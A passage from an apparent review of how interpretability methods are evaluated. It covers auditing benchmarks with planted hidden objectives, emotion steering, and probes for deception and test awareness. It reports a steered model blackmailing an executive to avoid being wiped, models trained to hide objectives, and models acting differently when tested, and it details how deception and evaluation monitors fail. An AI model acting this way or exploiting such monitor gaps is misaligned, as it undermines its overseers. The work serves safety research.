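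The same researchers also found that narrow training does not always leave a readable shift in activations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions, for example to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. When they read the average activation differences with Patchscope, almost none of the words were related to the bias, even in models trained without any unrelated data.

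The design of the training data may explain this. The models learned only to output an answer choice, so pushing every input towards medical words would not have helped them. For each bias, 500 of the 2,000 examples left out the triggering detail and rewarded the ordinary answer, so a model that always preferred the biased answer would have done worse on those examples. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, and the researchers did not test it separately.

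The two groups give opposite advice as a result. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trait. Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data unless there is a separate reason to. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the model picked up habits such as bullet points from the added data. Their medical models had no trace to remove, so mixing could only do harm. Mixing still makes sense for models trained on large sets of similar documents.

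Wang and colleagues prefer to move the finished model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the two sets of weights:

**W** = (1 − q)**W**_base + q**W**_tuned.

In one model with an age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while reducing it further began to weaken the bias. As q fell over the whole range, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. But models that kept more of the original's performance were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Across the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models with higher medical accuracy, and less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality.

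### What a planted-trait benchmark measures

These results matter most for benchmarks that score a method by whether it finds a planted trait. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an influential early test, an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model whose trainers had given it a hidden objective. Three of the teams found the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test repeatable. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted every behaviour in two ways, with demonstrations and with documents, and then trained each resulting model not to confess, again in two ways. An automated investigator examined each of the 56 final models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its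 ten final guesses described the behaviour.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or altered activations raised success in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost 4 points on average in both groups with the stronger training.

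The most successful tool had a second model write openings for passages of plain text, which the model under investigation then continued. This tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group. Those models had learned their behaviour from plain documents, so having them continue plain text may bring out the training material. The tool didn't use activations, so the trace that fine-tuning leaves can evidently also help methods that don't examine the model's internals.

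A benchmark of models trained to have a known trait estimates how often a method finds traits planted in a particular way, but auditors want to know how often it would find traits that arose by accident. Suppose method A relies on the shift that fine-tuning can leave in a model, and finds 90% of traits with such a shift but only 10% of those without, while method B finds 50% of both. If 80% of the benchmark's models have the shift, A scores 74% and B scores 50%. If accidental traits leave no shift, A will find only 10% of them and B will still find 50%, so the benchmark ranks the methods in the wrong order for auditors. Adding more models made in the same way would make the scores more precise without correcting the ranking.

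Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour develops more diffusely, and that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the real problem. Their scores also depend on how well the investigator uses its tools, so a low score can mean that it neglected a good one. In two-thirds of the runs with a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it.

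There is still a strong case for planting traits. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a method, and they usually have no independent record of a trait that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues add that human auditors can't repeat the same game once they know the answer, whereas an automated investigator can start afresh every time. Without known answers, researchers would have to judge a method by whether its findings sound plausible, which is a much worse test.

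Failures on these benchmarks are also more informative than successes. If a method can't find a trait that training deliberately made strong, even with the original model for comparison, there is little reason to trust it on a weaker one. This reasoning applies only if the model is in good condition, given what Wang and colleagues found about damaged models. In AuditBench, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little with any group of models, which counts against those versions of the tools as that investigator used them.

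Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many ways, matched for trait strength and including distilled students as hard cases. This resembles the remedy from the grid-cell dispute, which was to vary the training target while holding performance fixed. Reporting a separate score for each kind of training would also help, because an average would not show that a method works on only one kind.

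### Emotion, character and refusal in ordinary chat models

Developers of commercial chat models train them on some of the concepts that researchers later look for, though usually not to test interpretability methods. During post-training, which follows pretraining, a model learns to refuse harmful requests, keep to a certain character and respond suitably to upset users. If a researcher then finds a direction for refusal or sadness, it might have formed in either stage. Examining the base model, which is the same network before post-training, can help determine which.

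Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. Steering with these vectors changed the model's behaviour. In a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped, it did so in 72% of trials when the researchers steered it towards "desperate" and in none when they steered it towards "calm".

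The researchers then measured the same vectors in the base model, just before it replied to each of a range of prompts. The two models' readings correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. Post-training had raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "exuberant", and these changes were similar for both sets of prompts (a correlation of 0.90). Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model largely inherited its emotion concepts from pretraining, and that post-training changed when they become active.

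That conclusion is plausible, since a model that predicts fiction and conversation has good reason to keep track of emotions. The correlations are weaker support than they look. The researchers derived the vectors from the post-trained model and assumed that they meant the same thing in the base model. But suppose post-training changes the activations only modestly, so that **h**_post = **h**_base + **d** with **d** small. Then for any direction **v** at all,

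**v**·**h**_post = **v**·**h**_base + **v**·**d** ≈ **v**·**h**_base,

and the two models' readings will be correlated whether or not **v** meant anything to the base model. Measuring the same correlation for random directions would show how much of the 0.83 to discount. Deriving a second set of vectors from the base model's own activations would be better still.

The base model's pretraining data probably included text about Claude, so the model may also have learned about the assistant it would later become. When the researchers asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, it called itself an AI assistant made to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which is Anthropic's own phrase. This exposure hardly matters for a general concept such as sadness, but it makes the base model a poor control for claims about the assistant's character.

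Minder and colleagues also used their average-difference method to compare models before and after chat training. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and training for a specialised domain left a weaker trace than training their model organisms did. This fits the idea that a constant shift comes from training data that are all alike. Chat training may still change concepts, since an average over the opening words of ordinary text will miss a change that appears only when someone asks for something dangerous.

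Another test compared chat models that had later learned false facts with the base models from before chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as when it had the original chat models for comparison, even though the differences now included the effects of all the chat training. Comparing a base model with a finished model therefore can't show on its own which stage of training caused a difference, but comparing copies saved after each stage can.

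In a fuller comparison for refusal, researchers would label one set of requests as harmful or harmless, train one probe on the base model's activations and another on the chat model's, and test both probes on both models. If the base model's own probe works on new requests, the distinction between harmful and harmless was available before post-training. If only the chat model's probe works, and only on the chat model, post-training probably made the distinction linearly readable. Even in the first case, post-training could have created the link between distinguishing harmful requests and refusing them.

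## What the probe learns from its own training data

A probe always learns from labels for the concept, but the network may never have received any, because researchers usually probe a finished network without changing it. A flexible probe can use its labels to learn a distinction that the network never made. Even a simple probe can learn a difference between the two groups of examples that is easier to detect than the concept, such as their format. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset often reveals neither problem, because those examples follow the same labelling rule and contain the same easier difference.

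### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a task that no network could have learned beforehand. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word an arbitrary tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "run" happened to draw the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

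selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2% of words with the correct part of speech and scored 71.2% on the control task, which uses arbitrary tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was marginally more accurate on real parts of speech, but its success is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could also learn arbitrary tags for most words.

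The control task measures how much a probe can memorise, but a probe that could have memorised a word's usual tag may have used grammatical information instead. Selectivity therefore does not measure the share of the accuracy that comes from the network.

Selectivity can still change the comparison between two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can probably identify individual words there more easily and use them to guess the tags. Hewitt's blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, also compares ELMo's second layer with a random baseline representation. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.0% on ELMo and 97.1% on the baseline, which suggests that ELMo's training had added nothing, but selectivity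 was 10.8 points higher on ELMo. Hewitt takes such results as a reason to reopen the question of which representation encodes grammar better, not as an answer to it.

### Selectivity depends on the probe

The main objection to selectivity is that researchers can change it without changing the network. When Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, while accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same kind of probe with the same settings. Hewitt and Liang recommend selectivity partly as a guide to designing probes.

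*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that needs less tuning. It is the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the probe predicts each new batch of labels after training on the earlier ones, and a label to which it gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the activations make a regular pattern easy to find, the probe learns it from a few examples and later labels take few bits. Arbitrary tags continue to take many bits for longer, because the earlier labels give no way to predict the tag of a new word. The total still depends on the probe, but it reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy.

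Another objection is that success with random labels may not come entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing probes that work by giving a language model a learned prompt. These probes scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below their score on the real task, although the paper's other tests had suggested that they learn little by themselves. Even when the labels are random, activations that distinguish words clearly make the control task easier, which probably also explains the difference between ELMo's layers.

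Control labels have to preserve the shortcut that researchers suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had higher AUCs than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, and position alone can't explain that gap.

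High selectivity does not rule out other shortcuts. Suppose every false statement in a dataset ends with an exclamation mark. A linear probe that detects exclamation marks would score nearly 100% on the real labels and about 50% on new statements with random labels. Its selectivity would be close to the maximum even though it had learned nothing about falsehood.

### When the examples differ in something easier

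The horse experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shows how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such correlates. Probes trained without the target concept averaged 74%, where guessing gives 50%. They therefore beat chance by 24 points, about three-quarters of the 31-point margin for ordinary probes. The researchers also compared directions for different concepts that share a setting. The directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44, lower than the average of 0.62 between an ordinary probe and its counterpart trained without the target concept.

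Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that people rarely question a direction they found with labels, because it already has a name. A direction found without labels has to be interpreted first, so researchers examine what activates it. The group recommends examining labelled directions too, for example by checking whether the part of the image that raises the probe's score contains the object. In their tests, probes designed to match concepts to locations in the image generally represented the concepts better.

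The choice of images also affects the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used the same methods with two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain a network that classified scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. When they labelled 123 of its neurons with the concepts that best matched each neuron's activity, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

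They also trained a direction for each of 32 concepts on each dataset. The directions had average AUCs of about 0.9 on their own datasets, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but in 0.5% of ADE20k images, so a dog probe trained on one dataset may rely on surroundings that are rare in the other.

A low cosine makes it hard to call either direction the network's direction for "dog", though it doesn't prove that either is wrong, since many directions can separate the same examples when the activation vectors have many dimensions. The directions were much more similar when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the dataset and removed the concept (0.62) than when Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the concept and changed the dataset (0.08). The two studies used different networks and images, so the figures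 aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the dataset can influence a direction more than the concept does.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset that resembles the network's training data. They also found that the concepts in an explanation were often harder to learn than the scene they were supposed to explain. For instance, the explanation for "bathroom" included "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", and all its concepts were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A bathtub probe trained on ordinary photographs might therefore detect bathrooms more easily than bathtubs.

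### Harmful requests and the way people phrase them

Safety researchers want to use probes to monitor language models for harmful requests, deception and signs that a model recognises it is being tested. These concepts are hard to separate from wording, because people write harmful requests, test questions and instructions to lie in characteristic ways.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%, so high accuracy on these datasets hardly required the activations.

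The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe should classify these rewritten requests as harmless. For a probe on Gemma-3-4b, accuracy fell from 99.0% on the original AdvBench requests (a standard harmful set) to 24.4% on the rewritten ones, meaning that it called about three-quarters of the harmless requests harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests, accuracy recovered to 82.7%. Probes on two larger models fell to 20.6% and 26.4% and recovered to 96.0% and 99.8%. Slightly odd English such as "make a bread" may have contributed to the drop, but the pattern of the request was clearly a strong cue.

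Probes could also miss harmful requests. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B learned to distinguish forbidden questions from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. It scored 99.4% on held-out examples from those two datasets but 0.4% on AdvBench, where it classified almost every harmful request as harmless. AdvBench consists of instructions, such as requests to write malicious code, so the probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions. The researchers did not test that explanation for this case.

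Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that such probes capture surface patterns rather than harmfulness. That is a fair conclusion about probes trained on these data, but it doesn't show that the models fail to represent harmfulness. Harmfulness and phrasing both predicted the training labels almost perfectly, so training didn't favor a probe that detects harmfulness over one that detects phrasing.

### Recognising a test, or recognising multiple choice

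A language model that can detect when it is being tested might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Several groups have therefore trained probes for this "evaluation awareness" by contrasting benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions are often multiple-choice and users' messages rarely are, so a prompt's format predicts its label.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied prompt format and label separately in Llama-3.1-8B. She trained one probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests matched in length. She then had another model rewrite the user requests as benchmark items, and trained a second probe on data that paired each format with each label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation".

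| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained with formats mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts labelled "evaluation" | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output depended almost entirely on format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting the layout rather than formality.

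The second probe's success is less convincing. Its casual "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and nothing in them indicated a test. A probe could classify all four groups by learning which datasets they came from, and it would still do well on held-out prompts from those datasets. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the data are stand-ins. The experiment is good evidence that the usual probe detects format, but mixing the formats did not necessarily produce one that detects awareness of being tested.

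Other researchers avoid this contrast by building directions from closely matched prompts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used pairs such as the same question about whether the model knew it was being evaluated, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. It compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests testing or real use. It argues that this matching makes the direction unlikely to reflect unrelated features.

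Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the remaining wording matters. Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then used all 36 pairings with identical task text. Each pairing gave a direction, the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37.

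Changing the wording even reversed the correlation between model size and the probe's score. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another, while the description of the test stayed the same. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but the sign also changed with the wording in two other model families. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both results fall within the range Noël produced by changing the wording.

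The two classes in the test set also differ in vocabulary. Many studies score their directions on the same 400 prompts, and a classifier that only counted words separated the classes with an AUC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, so a comparison with prompt length would have missed most of the problem. A direction can therefore score well by responding to words such as "choices" and "write". The result doesn't show that words predict the classes better than activations do, because the word-counting classifier was trained on labelled prompts from this set and the directions were not.

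For a stricter baseline, Noël adapted the control task to directions that nobody trains on the test set. One published direction averages the difference between activations **a**_i and **b**_i for 204 questions, each answered in two ways. Noël gave every difference a random sign,

**d** = (1/n) Σ s_i(**a**_i − **b**_i), where each s_i is +1 or −1,

which keeps the calculation but removes the meaning. These meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values, partly because the score always uses the best layer. The published scores may still contain some information about evaluation awareness, but much less than their size suggests. Noël says explicitly that this is a criticism of the measurement, not a claim that models can't represent being tested.

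### Lies, role-play and following instructions

A common way to train a deception probe is to instruct a model to be honest in one set of examples and dishonest in another. The instruction then predicts the label just as well as lying does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) checks for this by inserting responses that state no value and so cannot be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions. As with the horse-free images, the probes succeeded even though the concept had been removed.

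von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. At first, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character prompt.

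They also tested whether the probes detect truth or just whether an answer follows instructions. For example, a model might be asked "What is 7+6?" and told to answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, is in round brackets, so only the false answer, in square brackets, follows the instruction. The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the published probes and the researchers' new one.

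| Contrast in the probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
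| True and false statements, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 means that a probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. In the obedience test, the published probes therefore consistently scored the obedient false answer as more truthful.

von Klinski and colleagues suggest that obedience, the likelihood of each answer and cues in the prompt together explain why several probes failed under the character prompt. Obedience can't be the whole explanation. The probe with the lowest obedience score in the table, 0.032, lost almost nothing under the character prompt. The prompts used in training fit the pattern better. The two published probes in the table that saw true and false examples after the same kind of prompt held up, while the two that saw them after different instructions fell below chance. This is a comparison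 between a few probes that differ in other ways too, so it is a hypothesis and not a controlled result.

The new probe's perfect obedience score is unsurprising, because its training data included instructions to answer wrongly. Its score of 0.976 under the character prompts is better evidence, because those characters were not in its training data. The three tests for confounds can still miss problems. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

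Researchers also disagree about which answers a deception probe should flag. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published probes on text that is false but not meant to deceive, including sarcasm, translated lies and statements by characters such as a medieval peasant. They labelled all of it honest, but the probes often flagged it as deceptive. By contrast, von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answer as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could mislead a user in the same way. A probe that treated every false statement in character as a lie would pass von Klinski and colleagues' test but fail the one by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues. Better data can't settle this, so researchers need to define the concept before they label examples.

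Gupta and colleagues recommend testing every deception probe on cases such as sarcasm and honest mistakes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to use separate probes for different kinds of deception. They found that the choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and concluded that the instructions capture deceptive intent. The check with responses that state nothing suggests that some of these probes instead detect the instruction itself.

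### Explainers that answer in words

Some interpretability tools, such as activation oracles and Patchscope, describe activations in ordinary sentences instead of giving a score. They are easier to use than a probe, but they rely on a language model that learned many facts in its own training. If that model receives another model's activations from the text "The currency of the United States" and outputs "dollar", the answer may have come from the activations, or the explaining model may have decoded only that the text was about the United States and supplied the answer from its own training.

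Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether explainers provide any information that the input text does not. They examined Patchscope and LIT. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does. They used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, on subjects such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscope 38%. The same model answered 64% correctly when given only the text and the question. With another model, using the text alone produced more correct answers than either method.

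The activations may have just carried the input text. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. That language model's answers were about as accurate as LIT's on average. An explainer can therefore succeed on these questions without reading anything that the studied model added to its input.

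The researchers also fine-tuned the studied model on facts about invented people, which the explainer had not been trained on. When the facts matched what a name might suggest, LIT named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, accuracy fell to 3%. With fantasy names and made-up attributes, accuracy was zero for both methods on all six kinds of fact. With the shuffled facts, the explainers' answers matched the original facts better than the ones the studied model had learned, so the answers were apparently guesses based on the names.

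The researchers also reversed the experiment by teaching fantasy facts only to the explainer. The studied model knew none of the answers, but the explainer still got some right, with LIT scoring between 12% and 45%. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful explainer would have scored zero. That is slightly too strict, because the explainer had learned the possible answers to each question, at most about ten, and would sometimes guess correctly. But uniform guessing alone can't easily explain the higher scores.

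The zero scores on fantasy facts may also have occurred because the facts were hard to read from those activations by any method. In a larger version of the fantasy dataset, an ordinary linear probe found the right attribute only 18% to 38% of the time. A better test would use facts that a probe can read easily, but that the input text does not reveal and the explainer does not know. The tests of activation oracles on model organisms used unrelated prompts, which at least kept the trait out of the text.

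### Agents that recall published results

Researchers now also use language models as agents that plan and run interpretability experiments. A natural way to evaluate such an agent is to ask it to repeat a published study, but the agent's training data may include the paper.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six published analyses to reproduce. In each, earlier researchers had identified the parts of a language model that perform a small task and described what each part does. One well-known analysis covers how GPT-2, a small language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The agent could design its own prompts, change activations and inspect the results. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations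 matched the published ones, and the agent appeared to do well.

The researchers then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John analysis without letting it run any experiments. It listed parts of the network by layer and number and described their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the study, so it might have recognised the expected answer. Claude's ordinary reports would not have revealed that it knew the study, because it did not mention this, usually avoided the paper's terminology, and still made mistakes. For some other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

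To find out how far the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The agent's accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7. Recalling the paper therefore can't account for all of its success, since accuracy from recall alone should not depend on α. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it recalled what the noise hid.

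The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers described one part of a different model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published description would lose marks for a reasonable conclusion.

They therefore propose a test that doesn't use the published answers. If two parts of a network do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the network's output very little. They measured this change for every pair of parts and scored how well an agent had grouped similar parts together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John task, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. An agent can't raise this score just by matching the wording of a published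 explanation, but it could still reproduce groups it remembers. The test also doesn't measure whether the agent has described each group's job correctly.

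## Choosing layers, features and prompts on the test data

Even a probe with sound labels and well-matched examples gets an inflated score if researchers try many versions and score the best one on the same examples they used to pick it. This is double dipping, as in the voxel-selection experiments. A large language model has dozens of layers to choose from, a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and a steering vector can have any strength.

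### How high the best chance score gets

Suppose a probe that has learned nothing about falsehood classifies 200 test statements, half of them false. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If researchers score K such probes and the scores are independent, the best one averages about

50 + 3.5 × m_K,

where m_K is the average largest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 32 draws m_K is about 2.07, and for 16,384 it is about 3.97. The best of 32 layers therefore averages about 57%, and the best of 16,384 features about 64%, although none of them carries any information. On new statements, each winner's expected accuracy is 50% again.

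| Test statements | One chance probe | Best of 32 | Best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| 800 | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 51% | 53% |

Multiplying the number of candidates by 512 roughly doubles the inflation, and quadrupling the test set halves it. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated changes to the software around AI agents, gives an upper bound on this inflation. If the noise in each score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the winning score among K candidates exceeds that candidate's true value by at most s√(2 ln K) on average. In that study s was 2.3 points for a single run, so the bound was 5 to 6 points for 10 to 30 candidates. The researchers measured the winners again before reporting them.

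The bound holds even if the scores are correlated, but correlation, such as that between neighbouring layers, usually makes the inflation much smaller. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.9 the best of 32 chance layers averages about 52% instead of 57%. The inflation also shrinks if one layer is much better than the others, because that layer will score highest despite the noise. It is largest when the layers have similar true accuracies, and it can occur even when those accuracies are high. If 32 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best would score about 94% on 200 statements.

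### Measurements of the gap

Few researchers have measured how much choosing on the test data raises scores in practice. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 12 layers in each of 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They divided each task's 800 examples into three folds and chose the layer for each fold using the other two. Choosing the layer on the same examples used to score it gave scores only 0.1 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the task. Twelve independent probes with a true accuracy of 75% would have produced a gap of about 2.5 points, but we would expect smaller gaps from layers that contain overlapping information.

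*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) found a larger gap in networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. In 36 comparisons, choosing the layer by its test score raised the result by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer, but the advantage reversed when the researchers chose the layer on separate validation data. For one model, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

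Jeon and colleagues calculated the difference as

max_s M_s(test) − M_ŝ(test),

where M_s is layer s's score and ŝ is the layer that did best on the validation data. This difference can never be negative, and it combines two effects. The test score of the winner may be too high, but validation data from different people may also have picked a worse layer. The 0.034 is therefore a fair estimate of how much the reported number changed, and a less certain estimate of how much was pure inflation.

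*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a better measure for the second purpose. It concerns the choice between saved copies of a model, but researchers could use it for layers or features. They would split the test set into halves S and S′, choose a layer r on S, and compare it with a layer c fixed in advance:

[A_S(r) − A_S(c)] − [A_S′(r) − A_S′(c)],

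where A is accuracy on the given half. The same choice is scored twice, so any consistent difference comes from having chosen r on S. Averaging over many random splits would make the estimate steadier.

### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder feature by reading the text that activates it most. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes a pipeline that then uses a language model to check whether another passage that activates the feature fits the same concept. Researchers didn't use this second passage to name the feature, but they selected it in the same way, usually from the same body of text. If a feature activates only on passages about ovens and someone names it "cooking", every passage in the test will fit the name. Passages about frying would show that the name is too broad, but the test leaves them out because they don't activate the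 feature.

The best-known warning comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which found that a neuron in an early language model seemed to represent different concepts in different datasets. Among 164,246 Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and cases.

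The researchers then read sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of those that most activated a random direction, and 14% of those drawn at random. Across the four text collections, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of the activation space. Each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences.

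Testing on more questions from Quora would have confirmed the name "meanings of songs". Fresh data removes selection circularity only for the kind of text it comes from, so a name meant to describe a feature in general needs to be tested on several kinds of text.

Researchers also make a selection when they present the features with the best-scoring names. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) named and scored about 250 features several times, using different random draws of activating text from the same collection. Average scores stayed stable, but on three of the four measures, the ten highest-scoring features from different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

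Their reliability figures show how far a top score should fall on a new draw. In one test, a language model is given a feature's name and predicts which passages activate it. For the smaller of their two models, stable differences between features explained about 18% of the variance in these scores. A feature that scored 0.30 above average would therefore be expected to score only about 0.05 above average the next time (0.18 × 0.30). When the test was to predict the activation at each word, stable differences explained about 0% of the variance.

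The way a pipeline selects its snippets can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features. Each test shows a language model a short snippet with some words marked and asks whether the marked words fit the feature's name. The pipeline had centered 91% of the activating snippets on the token with the strongest activation. A rule that ignored the name and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and under a different assumption about them the rule scored 0.880. Another rule, which only counted the marks and did not depend on that assumption, scored 0.969.

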